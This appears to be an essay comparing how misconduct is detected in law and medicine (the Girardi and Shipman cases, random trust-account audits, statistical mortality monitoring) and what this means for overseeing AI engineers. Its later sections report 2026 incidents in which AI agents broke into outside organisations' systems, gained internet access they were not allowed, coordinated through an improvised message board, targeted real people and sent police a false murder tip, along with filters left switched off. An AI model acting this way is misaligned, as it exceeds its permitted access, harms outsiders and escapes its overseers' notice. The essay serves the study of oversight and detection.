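Other professionals can often see bad work that a patient or client can't. For *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences* (2010), DesRoches, Rao and colleagues surveyed a national sample of American doctors in seven specialties in 2009, and 1,891 of the 2,938 eligible doctors replied. The researchers asked them whether, in the past three years, they had had direct personal knowledge of a colleague in their hospital, group or practice who was impaired or incompetent to practise.

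Seventeen percent, or 309 doctors, had known of such a colleague. Of these, 67% had reported the most recent one to a hospital, clinic, professional society or other authority. The rate was 76% among doctors who worked in hospitals or clinics but only 44% among those in practices of one or two doctors. DesRoches and colleagues suggest that doctors in small practices may not know how to report someone, or may fear losing the patient referrals they depend on from other doctors.

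Doctors trained abroad reported 45% of the time, compared with 73% for graduates of American medical schools. Doctors from underrepresented minorities were also less likely to report. The researchers thought people who already felt like outsiders might be more afraid of retaliation.

The most common reason for staying silent, given by 19% of the 309, was the belief that someone else was dealing with the problem. Another 15% thought nothing would happen if they reported, and 12% feared retribution. These reasons call for different remedies, since confidentiality may help a doctor who fears retribution but not one who expects the report to be ignored.

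The 67% figure probably overstates how often reports reach a licensing board. A doctor who told only the hospital counted as having reported, even if the hospital never told the board. Doctors may also have been reluctant to admit that they had stayed silent, as DesRoches and colleagues acknowledge, although some may have wrongly judged a competent colleague to be incompetent. The survey also could not count incompetent doctors whose colleagues had noticed nothing.

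Lawyers in most American states have a similar duty to report serious misconduct by other lawyers. California did not adopt a reporting rule until 2023, after the State Bar of California put options out for public comment that March. In principle, lawyers should make better informants than clients. *Exploring Lawyer Misconduct* (Piquero, Meitl and colleagues, 2016) points out that lawyers know the rules and how to support an allegation with evidence, but that some may complain to get back at an opponent.

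### Thomas Girardi and the complaints that led nowhere

California adopted its reporting rule after the state's worst disciplinary scandal, in which the bar had received many complaints about Thomas Girardi. Girardi became a lawyer there in 1965 and grew famous for winning money for injured people, including in the pollution case behind the film *Erin Brockovich*. According to Gail (2025), in *The Talented Mr. Girardi*, he stole more than $100 million from clients over forty years.

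The State Bar of California's *Open Letter Regarding the State Bar's Thomas V. Girardi Disclosure* (2022) lists 205 disciplinary matters about Girardi, the first from August 1982. About 120 concerned client trust accounts. By February 1984 the bar had a complaint alleging misappropriation, among other things. It closed the case for insufficient evidence almost 21 months later, and its governors refused a request for review.

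On August 18, 1992, the State Bar of California closed at least six Girardi matters with confidential outcomes, including two that involved alleged misappropriation. Three other cases ended in a private reproval. According to the bar's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), it became public only when prosecutors attached it to their 2021 petition to disbar him. He received no public discipline until the California Supreme Court disbarred him in June 2022.

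Corruption was part of the reason. Investigators from an outside law firm interviewed 74 witnesses and found that Girardi, through his firm, had given a bar employee, Tom Layton, and his wife gifts and payments worth an estimated $1 million or more. The investigators also found the firing of two prosecutors who wanted to discipline Girardi questionable, according to the State Bar of California. At least once, Girardi used his connections at the bar to discourage people from complaining.

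But the known corruption touched only a small share of the cases. The State Bar of California's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) counts at least nine that went to employees with ties to Girardi, and the bar had opened 136 before his firm collapsed. A separate review of 115 old files found no sign of his influence, but it found many complaints that staff had closed without a full investigation or despite facts that called for discipline. Bribes are unlikely to leave evidence in a file, so the number of tainted cases may be higher. Still, ordinary weaknesses in the system probably protected him more often than bribery did.

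The bar's own account shows several such weaknesses. It needed "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than Massachusetts uses. Staff checked past complaints against a lawyer by hand and had no general rule for weighing them, so they could treat the latest report of missing money as an isolated dispute. Until February 2022, they could also drop a case because the complainant had withdrawn or settled. Some of the Girardi matters ended this way, and a lawyer who held plenty of other clients' money could presumably afford to settle with the few who complained. The California State Auditor found that the bar closed many cases with measures such as warning letters but had no clear policies on when staff should use them.

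The staff who screen complaints may influence the result more than the panel that judges them does. Piquero and colleagues examined a sample of Florida cases from 2001–2002. Of 117 complaints that staff sent to a grievance committee, the committee closed only 12, took minimal action on 35 and recommended a sanction for 70. In California, 121 of Girardi's 205 matters ended at intake or after investigation without even a private measure.

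Girardi's downfall began outside the disciplinary system. He represented families of people killed when a Lion Air jet crashed in 2018, and Boeing had paid their settlements to his firm. Law & Crime's *Revealing 205 Complaints Against Tom Girardi in 40 Years* recounts that a Chicago firm working on the case with him told the federal judge that the clients weren't getting their money. At a hearing in December 2020 the judge demanded an explanation, and a bankruptcy petition against Girardi's firm followed that month.

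The bar then received 69 more complaints in less than two years, after 136 in the previous 38, which is about ten times the earlier annual rate. Publicity may have encouraged people who had long known about the theft to complain, but others had probably not known, even though Girardi already had one of the longest complaint files in California. According to the IRS's *Former plaintiffs' lawyer Tom Girardi sentenced to more than 7 years* (2025), he told clients that their settlements had not arrived, or that he couldn't release the money until they had dealt with tax obligations or obtained a judge's approval.

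### Harold Shipman and the patients who could not complain

Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who murdered his patients. A public inquiry concluded that he had killed about 250 people between 1971 and 1998 and positively identified 218 of them, according to The National Archives. The Shipman Inquiry's *First Report* (2002) opens with the words of the judge who sentenced him: "None of your victims realised that yours was not a healing touch."

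Shipman's victims were dead and could not complain, and their families mostly saw a trusted doctor caring for a patient who then died. Dame Janet Smith, the judge who chaired the inquiry, said readers would have found it fanciful if a novelist had described how Shipman killed people, faced their relatives and walked away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Puts Number on Doctor's Toll*.

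Harold Shipman's many murders didn't expose him because each death looked natural to the people close to it, and the same trust protected him after each one. If the chances of discovery had instead been independent, at 1% for each of 250 killings, he would have had only about an 8% chance of escaping every time (0.99²⁵⁰).

Another doctor raised the alarm about Shipman. The Shipman Inquiry describes how concerns about his patients arose at the nearby Brooke practice, and how Dr Reynolds took those concerns to the coroner, who informed the police. Doctors at the practice signed cremation forms for Shipman's patients, so they could see how many were dying, which no single family could. Statistical monitoring might have revealed the same pattern years earlier.

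The first police investigation of Harold Shipman, in 1998, failed to stop him, and he was still practising when he killed Kathleen Grundy, whose will he had forged. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, removed him from its register only after a court convicted him of fifteen murders and the forgery in January 2000, according to the Gosport Independent Panel. A stricter council could have removed him sooner after his arrest, but it could not have acted on murders that nobody had reported.

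### What a complaint requires

Victims are most likely to complain when they know about the harm, can connect it to a particular person and gain something by reporting it. A client whose lawyer ignores her calls knows about the problem and who is responsible, and a complaint may get her an answer or her file back.

Knowing about the harm is probably the hardest condition to meet. Shipman's victims never knew, and some of Girardi's clients didn't know for years because he kept giving them innocent reasons for the delay. A hospital patient may have no way to tell a negligent injury from a complication of the illness, and an easier complaint form wouldn't help them do so.

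Harm is harder to trace to one person when more people share the work. Drug-related events were the most common kind in the Massachusetts hospitals, at 39% of the total. A patient who receives the wrong dose may not know whether the doctor, the pharmacist or the nurse made the mistake, but a disciplinary board needs a licence holder to charge.

People can have reasons other than money to report misconduct. In research by Marie Bismark, who also led the New Zealand complaints study, most complainants hoped to protect other people from similar harm, according to Scoop's *Complaints inspired by concern for future patients* (2006). That motive could lead people to report even when they have nothing to gain themselves, but it depends on their believing that the board will act. Girardi's early complainants would have had little reason to keep believing that.

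When victims can't complain, colleagues are the obvious people to report misconduct. They may know what happened and who did it, but they usually gain nothing by reporting it and can lose a friend, a source of business or a job. Chinmayi Sharma's plan for AI engineers would rely on colleagues' reports even more than medicine does, because the public would rarely see a breach.

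## Finding failures by inspection instead of complaint

A regulator that can't count on victims or colleagues to report a breach can look for breaches itself. Inspection means any check a regulator starts without a complaint, such as a random audit, an examination or statistical monitoring of results. Both law and medicine have tried it, mostly in narrow areas. The longest records concern the bank accounts where lawyers hold clients' money.

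### Random audits of client money

New Jersey lawyers hold almost three billion dollars of other people's money at any one time in their main trust accounts alone. The state requires every private law firm to reconcile its records of these accounts every month. Since July 1981 it has also sent auditors to firms chosen at random.

The New Jersey Office of Attorney Ethics' *Annual Report 2024* (2024) describes how the office audits law firms at random. A computer selects firms by matching randomly drawn four-digit numbers to the last digits of their telephone numbers, skipping any firm that has had a random audit in the past five years. The auditor gives two to four weeks' notice, interviews the responsible lawyer and tests the records, which takes about a day. If the auditor finds faults in the records, the firm gets a checklist and 45 days to confirm that it has corrected them. Most audits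 end there, but the auditor can refer a firm for disciplinary investigation.

Auditors visited 744 firms in 2024 and referred 45 of them. That year the state disciplined 16 lawyers whom only the audits had detected, and disbarred three of them. Since 1981 the audits have exposed 286 lawyers, 116 of whom lost their licences. By the office's own count, just under half of the 286 were disbarred or suspended, and the other 144 received censures, reprimands or admonitions. Yet the office writes that the vast majority of these cases were serious enough to end in disbarment or suspension.

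The audits found misconduct surprisingly often, given that a computer picked the firms at random. In 2024 they led to discipline for about 2.2 lawyers per 100 audits. New Jersey also received 2,925 grievances that year and disciplined 92 lawyers it had not found through audits or bank notices, or 3.1 per 100 grievances. A random audit was therefore about two-thirds as likely as a grievance to end in discipline. The comparison is rough, because many of the sanctions came from earlier years' cases, and some of the 92 lawyers were probably disciplined after a criminal conviction or a sanction in another state rather than a grievance.

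Random selection also lets the state estimate how much misconduct it is missing, which a count of complaints cannot do. Over the programme's history, 1.5% of audits have found serious violations, such as the theft of clients' money. New Jersey has 13,853 law firms, so if that rate still holds, about 200 have serious violations. The true rate may be higher, since firms have a few weeks to prepare and an auditor can miss things in a day. The audits also cover only money, so they don't detect other misconduct, such as neglecting clients.

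The audit programme is cheap. The New Jersey Disciplinary Oversight Committee's *2026 Attorney Discipline Budget Report* (2025) allots $1,018,316 to the salaries and benefits of the programme's seven staff, out of a proposed disciplinary budget of $19.3 million. That is about $1,400 per audit at the 2024 pace. Lawyers fund most of the disciplinary system through an annual charge, proposed at $225 each, and about $12 of that would pay for the audit staff. These figures exclude the cost of prosecuting the lawyers whom the auditors catch.

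New Jersey randomly audits about 5% of its law firms a year. A firm that faced the same odds every year would have a 42% chance of at least one audit in ten years and an 88% chance in 38 years, the length of time California received complaints about Thomas Girardi before his firm collapsed. An auditor could have compared Girardi's bank balance with what he owed his clients even if none of them suspected him. California had no random audits then, though it planned to introduce them in January 2025. In 2024 only eight states besides New Jersey had a working programme, the oldest of which was Iowa's, begun in 1973.

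The New Jersey Office of Attorney Ethics also believes that audits deter theft. It calls the effect "undeniably present" but "not quantifiable", which is more confident than the evidence allows. Connecticut, which began random audits in 2007, provides weak evidence that inspection changes which offences regulators pursue. According to Law360's *IOLTA Problems Topped Ethics Issues For Conn. Attys In 2025*, Connecticut lawyers were most often accused of breaking the rule on safekeeping clients' property, whereas neglect is the most common allegation in Illinois and Ohio. But safekeeping was also the most common allegation among the complaints Maryland investigated further, and Maryland has no random audits.

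### Automatic notices from banks

Unlike an auditor, a bank can monitor an account every day. Since 1985, New Jersey has required any bank that holds lawyers' trust accounts to agree to report every overdraft on them. The lawyer must then explain the overdraft, with documents, and usually hand over three months of records.

| New Jersey | Random audits | Overdraft notices |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Random selection | A payment the account can't cover |
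| Cases in 2024 | 744 audits | 184 notices |
| Sent for closer investigation | 45 | 53 |
| Lawyers disciplined in 2024 | 16 | 14 |
| Lawyers disciplined since the start | 286 | 295 |
| Lawyers disbarred since the start | 116 | 116 |

The office closed 131 of the 184 notices after reading the explanation. The bank had made the mistake in about a third of these cases, and the law firm had made an innocent one in slightly fewer. Even when a notice exposes a real breach, the cause may be mere ignorance. In an article reprinted in *The Miller Becker Seminar 2024* (Miller Becker Center for Professional Responsibility, 2024), Leslie Levin and Susan Fortney imagine a young lawyer who opens her own practice and asks her brother to keep the books. A bank notice leads to a grievance, and it turns out that neither of them understood the rules.

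Per case opened, overdraft notices lead to more discipline than audits do, and the bank does the monitoring. But the bank sends a notice only when an account runs short, and a lawyer who pays one client with another client's money can keep the balance above zero for years. A random audit can catch him because the auditor compares the balance with the total the firm owes its clients, and the balance falls short of that total from the day of the first theft.

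Of the 122 lawyers New Jersey disciplined in 2024, 30 were caught through audits or bank notices. These checks don't depend on client complaints, and they led to about a quarter of the state's discipline even though both cover only one kind of misconduct.

### Reviews of how a firm is run

Some regulators look at a firm's habits before anything has gone wrong. The Practice describes Arizona's practice-management programme as a pre-emptive audit of whether lawyers follow good management practices. It includes a self-evaluation questionnaire. Melissa Scott of the Mississippi Bar would like to copy the programme but doesn't have the staff, so she uses the questionnaire in training sessions, where lawyers go through it together and answer anonymously. This costs almost nothing, but because the answers are anonymous, the regulator can't tell which firms have problems.

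When New South Wales, in Australia, allowed law firms to become companies, it required those that did to maintain "appropriate management systems". The regulator turned this phrase into ten objectives, covering matters such as delay, communication, conflicts of interest and trust accounts, and required each of these firms to rate itself against them. In 2010 Christine Parker, Tahlia Gordon and Steve Mark published a study comparing complaints about the firms before and after they assessed themselves. Complaints per lawyer per year fell by about two-thirds.

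A fall that large is hard to dismiss. Parker, Gordon and Mark also found little sign that firms that rated themselves highly drew fewer complaints than firms that rated themselves poorly, so the benefit seems to have come from doing the assessment. The findings still call for caution, because Mark was the commissioner who ran the scheme and Gordon worked for him. The scheme also applied to every firm that incorporated, so there was no randomly chosen group of incorporated firms without the assessment to compare them with.

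The more basic objection is that complaints are an unreliable measure of the quality of legal advice. A firm that learns to return calls and explain its bills will receive fewer complaints even if its advice is no better.

A study from neighbouring Victoria seems to contradict the New South Wales result, though both could be correct. *Characteristics of Lawyers Who Are Subject to Complaints and Misconduct Findings*, by Sklar, Taouk and colleagues, analysed complaints against Victorian lawyers from 2005 to 2015. The odds of a complaint were higher for lawyers in incorporated practices, even though Victoria requires those practices to maintain the same kind of management systems. The New South Wales study compared firms with their own past, while the Victorian one compared different firms, and those that choose to incorporate may do work that attracts more complaints. Neither study can show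 whether lawyers' hidden conduct improved. To learn that, a regulator would have to audit a random sample of client files before and after firms assessed themselves, much as New Jersey audits accounts.

### Compulsory reports and periodic checks on doctors

American medical boards rely on compulsory reports from hospitals, much as bar regulators rely on notices from banks. The reports cost a board little because the hospital has already paid for the investigation.

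But a bank sends an overdraft notice automatically and loses nothing by doing so, while a hospital decides whether there is anything to report. A hospital has no duty to file if it restricts a surgeon for thirty days or fewer, or never examines the surgeon's work. It may also want to avoid publicity or keep a doctor who brings in patients. Colleagues can also stay silent, as did about a third of the doctors in the DesRoches survey who knew of an unfit colleague. A legal duty gives people a reason or an excuse to speak, but the regulator still depends on their willingness to do so.

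Britain avoids this difficulty by checking every doctor. Since December 2012, doctors have had to renew their licences, normally every five years, through a process called revalidation. They collect evidence of training, reviews of their own work, serious incidents, complaints, and feedback from colleagues and patients, and discuss it with an appraiser each year. A senior doctor, the responsible officer, then recommends that the General Medical Council renew the licence, postpone the decision or treat the doctor as refusing to take part.

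Revalidation covers doctors nobody has complained about, and it can identify those who have stopped keeping up with their field or who refuse any scrutiny. It also takes time from every doctor every year, including the great majority who are competent. It would be a poor way to find a doctor like Harold Shipman, because his patients trusted him and would have given him good reviews, and a doctor who assembles the evidence can leave out the worst of it. Regulators needed a record that Shipman did not control, such as the register of deaths.

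### The test that could have caught Shipman

Too many of Shipman's patients were dying, but a high number of deaths in one year may be bad luck, and a regulator who checks every doctor's figures every year will see many unlucky years. Arms manufacturers in the Second World War similarly needed to detect faulty production lines quickly without stopping good ones. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes how statisticians adapted the factories' methods to medicine.

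One of these methods, the sequential probability ratio test, keeps a running score that weighs two explanations against each other. Under one, patients die as often as expected. Under the other, the odds of death are higher by some factor R, often set at 2. Each patient's outcome moves the score towards whichever explanation fits it better. *Debate: what is the best method to monitor surgical performance?* gives the amounts for a patient whose expected chance of death is p:

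- if the patient dies, add log[R / (1 − p + Rp)]
- if the patient survives, add log[1 / (1 − p + Rp)], which is negative

With R = 2, the scores work out as follows.

| Expected chance of death | If the patient dies | If the patient survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.68 | −0.01 |
| 5% | +0.64 | −0.05 |
| 20% | +0.51 | −0.18 |
| 50% | +0.29 | −0.41 |

A death adds more to a doctor's score if the patient was likely to live than if the patient was gravely ill. This risk adjustment keeps the test from penalizing doctors who take on difficult patients. Among patients with a 5% risk of death, about thirteen survivals cancel one death. The score therefore tends to fall if a doctor's patients die at the expected rate and rise if their odds of death are double what was expected.

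The monitor chooses the alarm threshold in advance from the error rates it will accept. If it accepts a 5% chance of accusing a normal doctor and a 10% chance of missing a bad one, the threshold is roughly log(0.90 / 0.05), or 2.9. Five deaths among eleven patients who each had a 5% risk of dying would reach it. A related method, the cumulative sum chart, resets the score to zero whenever it would turn negative. Without the reset, a doctor with a long good record could do a lot of harm before the score reached the threshold.

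*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied the method to deaths among Shipman's patients aged 65 and over. The method would have raised an alarm in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the doctors he was compared with. Spiegelhalter and Best put the earlier alarm at the end of 1985, just before Shipman killed an 81-year-old woman whom the public inquiry counted as his 65th confirmed or probable victim. Most of the others on that count died later. An alarm in 1997 would have come only a year before his arrest.

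Even the 1985 alarm was possible only in theory, because nobody was compiling death rates for individual family doctors. The deaths were all on record, but the data needed to link them to each doctor's list of patients became available only in 1993, and even then it had to be assembled from several official datasets.

### The cost of false alarms

The inquiry into Shipman's murders commissioned a trial of monitoring family doctors' death rates. *Following Shipman* (Aylin, Best and colleagues, 2003) used deaths from 1993 to 1999 to draw cumulative sum charts for 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities. Its threshold was meant to detect 97% of doctors with substantially raised death rates, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Shipman and 32 other doctors crossed it.

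According to Plus' *Could maths have caught Shipman?*, a stricter test that looked for death rates about four times the expected level flagged Shipman and eleven other doctors. Spiegelhalter and Best report that many of the eleven doctors' patients had died in care homes, which probably explained the high figures. The charts had worked as designed, since these doctors' patients were dying more often than expected. But a high death rate does not by itself show that a doctor committed a crime, and the data included little about how ill the patients had been. Even after adjustment for age, death rates varied more than thirtyfold between doctors.

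England and Wales had about 27,000 family doctors. If they had crossed the thresholds as often as the doctors in the trial did, the looser test would have flagged nearly 900 and the stricter one about 320. Someone would have to investigate each of them discreetly, in case one was a murderer, and nearly all would be innocent. After years of false alarms, investigators might also stop taking alarms seriously and could then miss a real one.

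Killers have been harder to detect since 2004, when British patients began registering with a practice instead of an individual doctor, because colleagues' ordinary results dilute a murderer's. When researchers simulated 75 practices with Scottish death rates and added a murderer to one, the most sensitive charts reliably had a better than even chance of detection only if the murderer killed ten patients a year. The simulated monitoring lasted three years, so as many as thirty people could have died before the alarm. The charts also raised false alarms for more than 15% of practices. Such monitoring is a backstop for catching a prolific killer whom everyone else has missed. Spiegelhalter and Best thought it feasible with good data, but wanted regulators to treat an alarm only as a reason to look further.

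The method suits hospitals better because they treat many patients and can estimate the risk of a particular operation. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* tested it on 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts between 2002 and 2007. The automated test raised six yearly alerts at three hospitals, and the state's public reports had identified five at two hospitals. A regulator could easily investigate six alerts in nearly six years.

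England monitors its hospitals nationally. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* reports that researchers at Imperial College tracked death rates for 122 diagnoses and procedures at about 135 hospital trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals. With more than 16,000 combinations to track, too low a threshold would trigger many alarms by chance. After an alert, according to *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, the Care Quality Commission, which regulates English hospitals, could ask the trust to investigate, and a panel of clinicians and analysts then reviewed the trust's answer.

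*Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2011) describes how health regulators, which used to collect special data and inspect every institution regularly, came under pressure to reduce the burden. They can do so by using data that hospitals already produce to decide where to send inspectors. But a regulator that visits only where the figures look bad will miss problems the figures don't record. A few random visits would give it some idea of how much it is missing.

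### What inspection needs

In all these cases, inspection worked best when someone other than the person being inspected kept a record, whether or not anyone complained. Banks record every withdrawal from a trust account, for example, and the state registers every death. Revalidation and self-assessment are weaker because the doctor or the firm supplies much of the evidence. The record must also connect the event to a responsible person or firm, which is why the register of deaths was no help against Shipman in 1985.

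An inspector also needs a standard to judge a record against. An auditor can check a law firm's trust account without looking at any other firm, because the balance should equal what the firm owes its clients. The death rate among a doctor's patients, however, means little until someone has compared it with the rates for many similar doctors and allowed for how ill the patients were. Too few companies build frontier AI models for a regulator to learn what number of safety incidents is normal. It would do better with rules that an inspector can check in a single company, such as a requirement to complete a listed set of tests before release.

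Finally, the inspector needs a right to see the records. New Jersey's court rules require every private law firm to open its books, and a lawyer who refuses puts his licence at risk. This works because lawyers generally own their firms and control the files. An AI engineer's test results belong to her employer, and she may have no authority to show them to anyone. A licensing board with power only over licence holders could punish her for withholding the results but still never see them. Any right of inspection would have to bind her employer as well.

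## How AI safety failures come to light

A board that relied on complaints about AI engineers would need people in a position to complain, and who they are depends on where a failure shows. Users may notice it themselves. It may harm outsiders who have no idea that an AI was involved. It may leave traces only in the developer's own logs, or it may be a weakness, such as a missing safeguard, that hasn't yet hurt anyone. The detection chain runs from noticing to reporting to a board's verdict. AI engineers have no board, so nobody can observe the last step, but several incidents in 2026 offer evidence about the first two. (An incident is not proof of misconduct, since careful engineers also have accidents.)

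### Harm that users notice

An AI company's users are roughly like a lawyer's clients, and they can be quick to complain. In late April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered people and agreed with nearly everything they said. Users posted examples online, and within days OpenAI began to withdraw that version. OpenAI said some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model was slightly off, but the standard test results looked good and people in a small trial seemed to like it.

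Users are likely to notice when an answer is plainly wrong or an agent deletes their files. They are less likely to object to harm they enjoy, as people in OpenAI's trial apparently enjoyed it, and someone who gets help with a crime has good reason to keep quiet. Some users can't complain. After Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old, killed himself in April 2025, his parents looked through his phone and learned what ChatGPT had told him. They sued OpenAI that August.

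People who do notice a problem usually report it to the company or post about it on social media. A disciplinary board could collect these reports cheaply, but it couldn't tell from a bad answer alone whether an engineer skipped a test or ran every test properly and still missed the fault.

### Harm to people who do not know an AI caused it

The model-sharing site Hugging Face announced on July 16, 2026, that it had found an intruder in its systems earlier that week. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to a swarm of autonomous AI agents, but the company did not know which model powered them. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement.

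The agents belonged to OpenAI, which didn't know it either. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, but at first nobody connected it with the break-in. On July 20 OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) told the public on July 21.

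Hugging Face might have traced the attack to OpenAI from that address alone. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, one of them a computer-security company, during tests. Anthropic and the partner that built the tests had both believed there was no internet connection. Unlike Hugging Face, neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had detected the activity.

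The Philadelphia police are an even clearer example of a victim that couldn't have complained. On July 18, a Claude model that Anthropic was testing submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through the department's website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October. They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam. If a detective had read it, they would naturally have suspected a confused or malicious member of the public.

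An outsider has to notice the harm, realise that an AI caused it and work out whose AI it was. Hugging Face managed the first two within days using its own security team and AI tools, but most small organisations have neither.

### Failures recorded only in company logs

AI companies store transcripts of what their models do in tests, and a failure can go unnoticed in them for months. Anthropic found the three break-ins only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. It began searching 141,006 test runs on July 23 and by the next day had identified all three, the earliest of which dated from April.

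The search missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's staff found it in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in a set of runs they had wrongly left out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million, which a Claude model then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

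However complete the logs are, people notice only the failures in the parts they read. A company can search its logs thoroughly and quickly once it decides to, but Anthropic had no complaint to prompt a search. The January incident came to light because an outside investigator was about to ask for the files, much as a law firm might put its accounts in order when it hears that an auditor is coming.

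The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was faster. AISI's *Incident Report* recounts that on July 28 its security team saw data leaving a test system through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff traced this to an agent that had been targeting real people and organisations, and shut down the tests within an hour. They then reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise and found unsanctioned actions in ten. The activity had begun on July 25, and AISI admitted that general security monitoring had caught it after the fact and that a monitor watching the tests as they ran could have flagged it sooner.

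### Weaknesses that have not yet hurt anyone

A skipped test or a safeguard that someone forgot to switch on may never cause harm, and if it does, the harm may come long after the engineer has moved on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons were not running on the platforms where Anthropic's paid outside contractors chatted with its models and rated the answers. Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in an earlier safety report. It later raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

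This weakness had no victim to report it. The contractors could have noticed that a model answered questions it should have refused, but only if they had asked such questions and known that the filters were supposed to be on. The weakness resembles a lawyer's borrowing from a client account before the account runs short. New Jersey finds such lawyers by checking accounts at random. The equivalent for AI would be an employee who speaks up or an inspector who examines the safeguards before anything goes wrong.

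### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Incident in 2026 | Who found it | Time from first event to discovery | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face; OpenAI later identified its own agents | At most 5 days; 9 days for OpenAI | Hugging Face on July 16, OpenAI on July 21 |
| Claude models broke into three organisations, from April | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | About 3 months for the earliest | Anthropic, July 30 |
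| A fourth Claude break-in, January | Anthropic, gathering files for METR | About 7 months | Anthropic, September 9 |
| Agents in an AISI test targeted real people, July 25–28 | AISI's security team | About 3 days | AISI, August 4 |
| Claude sent police a false tip, July 18 | Anthropic | At most 81 days | Anthropic, October 9; the police confirmed it |
| Contractors used Claude models without permission, spring | An outsider, who sent a tip in April | Up to several weeks | Anthropic, in a later risk report |

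The 81 days end on October 7, when Anthropic notified the police, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Anthropic may have found the tip somewhat earlier. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

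A handful of publicised cases can't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many other failures went unnoticed or undisclosed. The table doesn't include every disclosure either, since OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or worrying model behaviour in September alone. Four break-ins at one company and one at another don't show which is safer. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts, and a company that searched none would report fewer break-ins even if just as many had happened.

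Victims also can't always check a developer's account. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers the police tip and several other cases, does not name the organisations involved. Anthropic gave good reasons, including the organisations' wishes and the danger of exposing weaknesses in their systems. It notified the government agencies concerned and briefed the White House. But the public learned that the Philadelphia police was one of the organisations because the department confirmed it.

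### Employees as complainants

Employees can see the logs and which safeguards are missing, so they are the people most likely to report failures that outsiders never see. At OpenAI, an internal team noticed early signs around May 26, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, when it saw agents using an improvised message board and gaining internet access that they weren't supposed to have. On June 27, a security alert led responders to a message board again, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

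Another alert followed on July 5, and this time responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. The responders took the service offline, made repairs and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The tests resumed on July 7. The managers responsible for incident response still did not realize that a message board existed or understand why it mattered. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

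Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone hid the problem. Its staff resembled the hospital workers in the federal review, who often failed to record an injury because they did not regard it as harm. Whistleblower protection does little for people who don't think they have anything to report. A licensed profession might do better if its code specified exactly which events to report and it trained engineers to recognise them. But the code would have needed such a rule before May 2026, when few people expected agents to communicate in this way.

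Some employees recognise a danger but have reasons to stay silent. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report, and Sam Altman apologised. Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain common in the industry because a developer's methods are valuable to its competitors. These agreements also cover most of the evidence an engineer would need to show that a colleague had been careless.

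In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that existing whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board of directors, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted protection for staff who went public after other channels had failed.

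### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, wrote some of these requests into law, effective January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing or gagging certain employees who report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on what they have done in response.

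The protection excludes contractors and covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a skipped test may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident, and a false police tip falls far short of that. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. Legislators would have to add a professional board to this list if they wanted engineers to report one another to it.

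SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within fifteen days of discovering them, and the public can report them too. But most categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, so few of the incidents in the table would clearly qualify.

Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. They can take a breach to the press if they have reported it and seen no proper response, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. The EU's AI Office opened an online channel for reporting breaches in November 2025. Because the directive concerns breaches of law, it may not protect someone who reports a worrying decision that no rule forbids.

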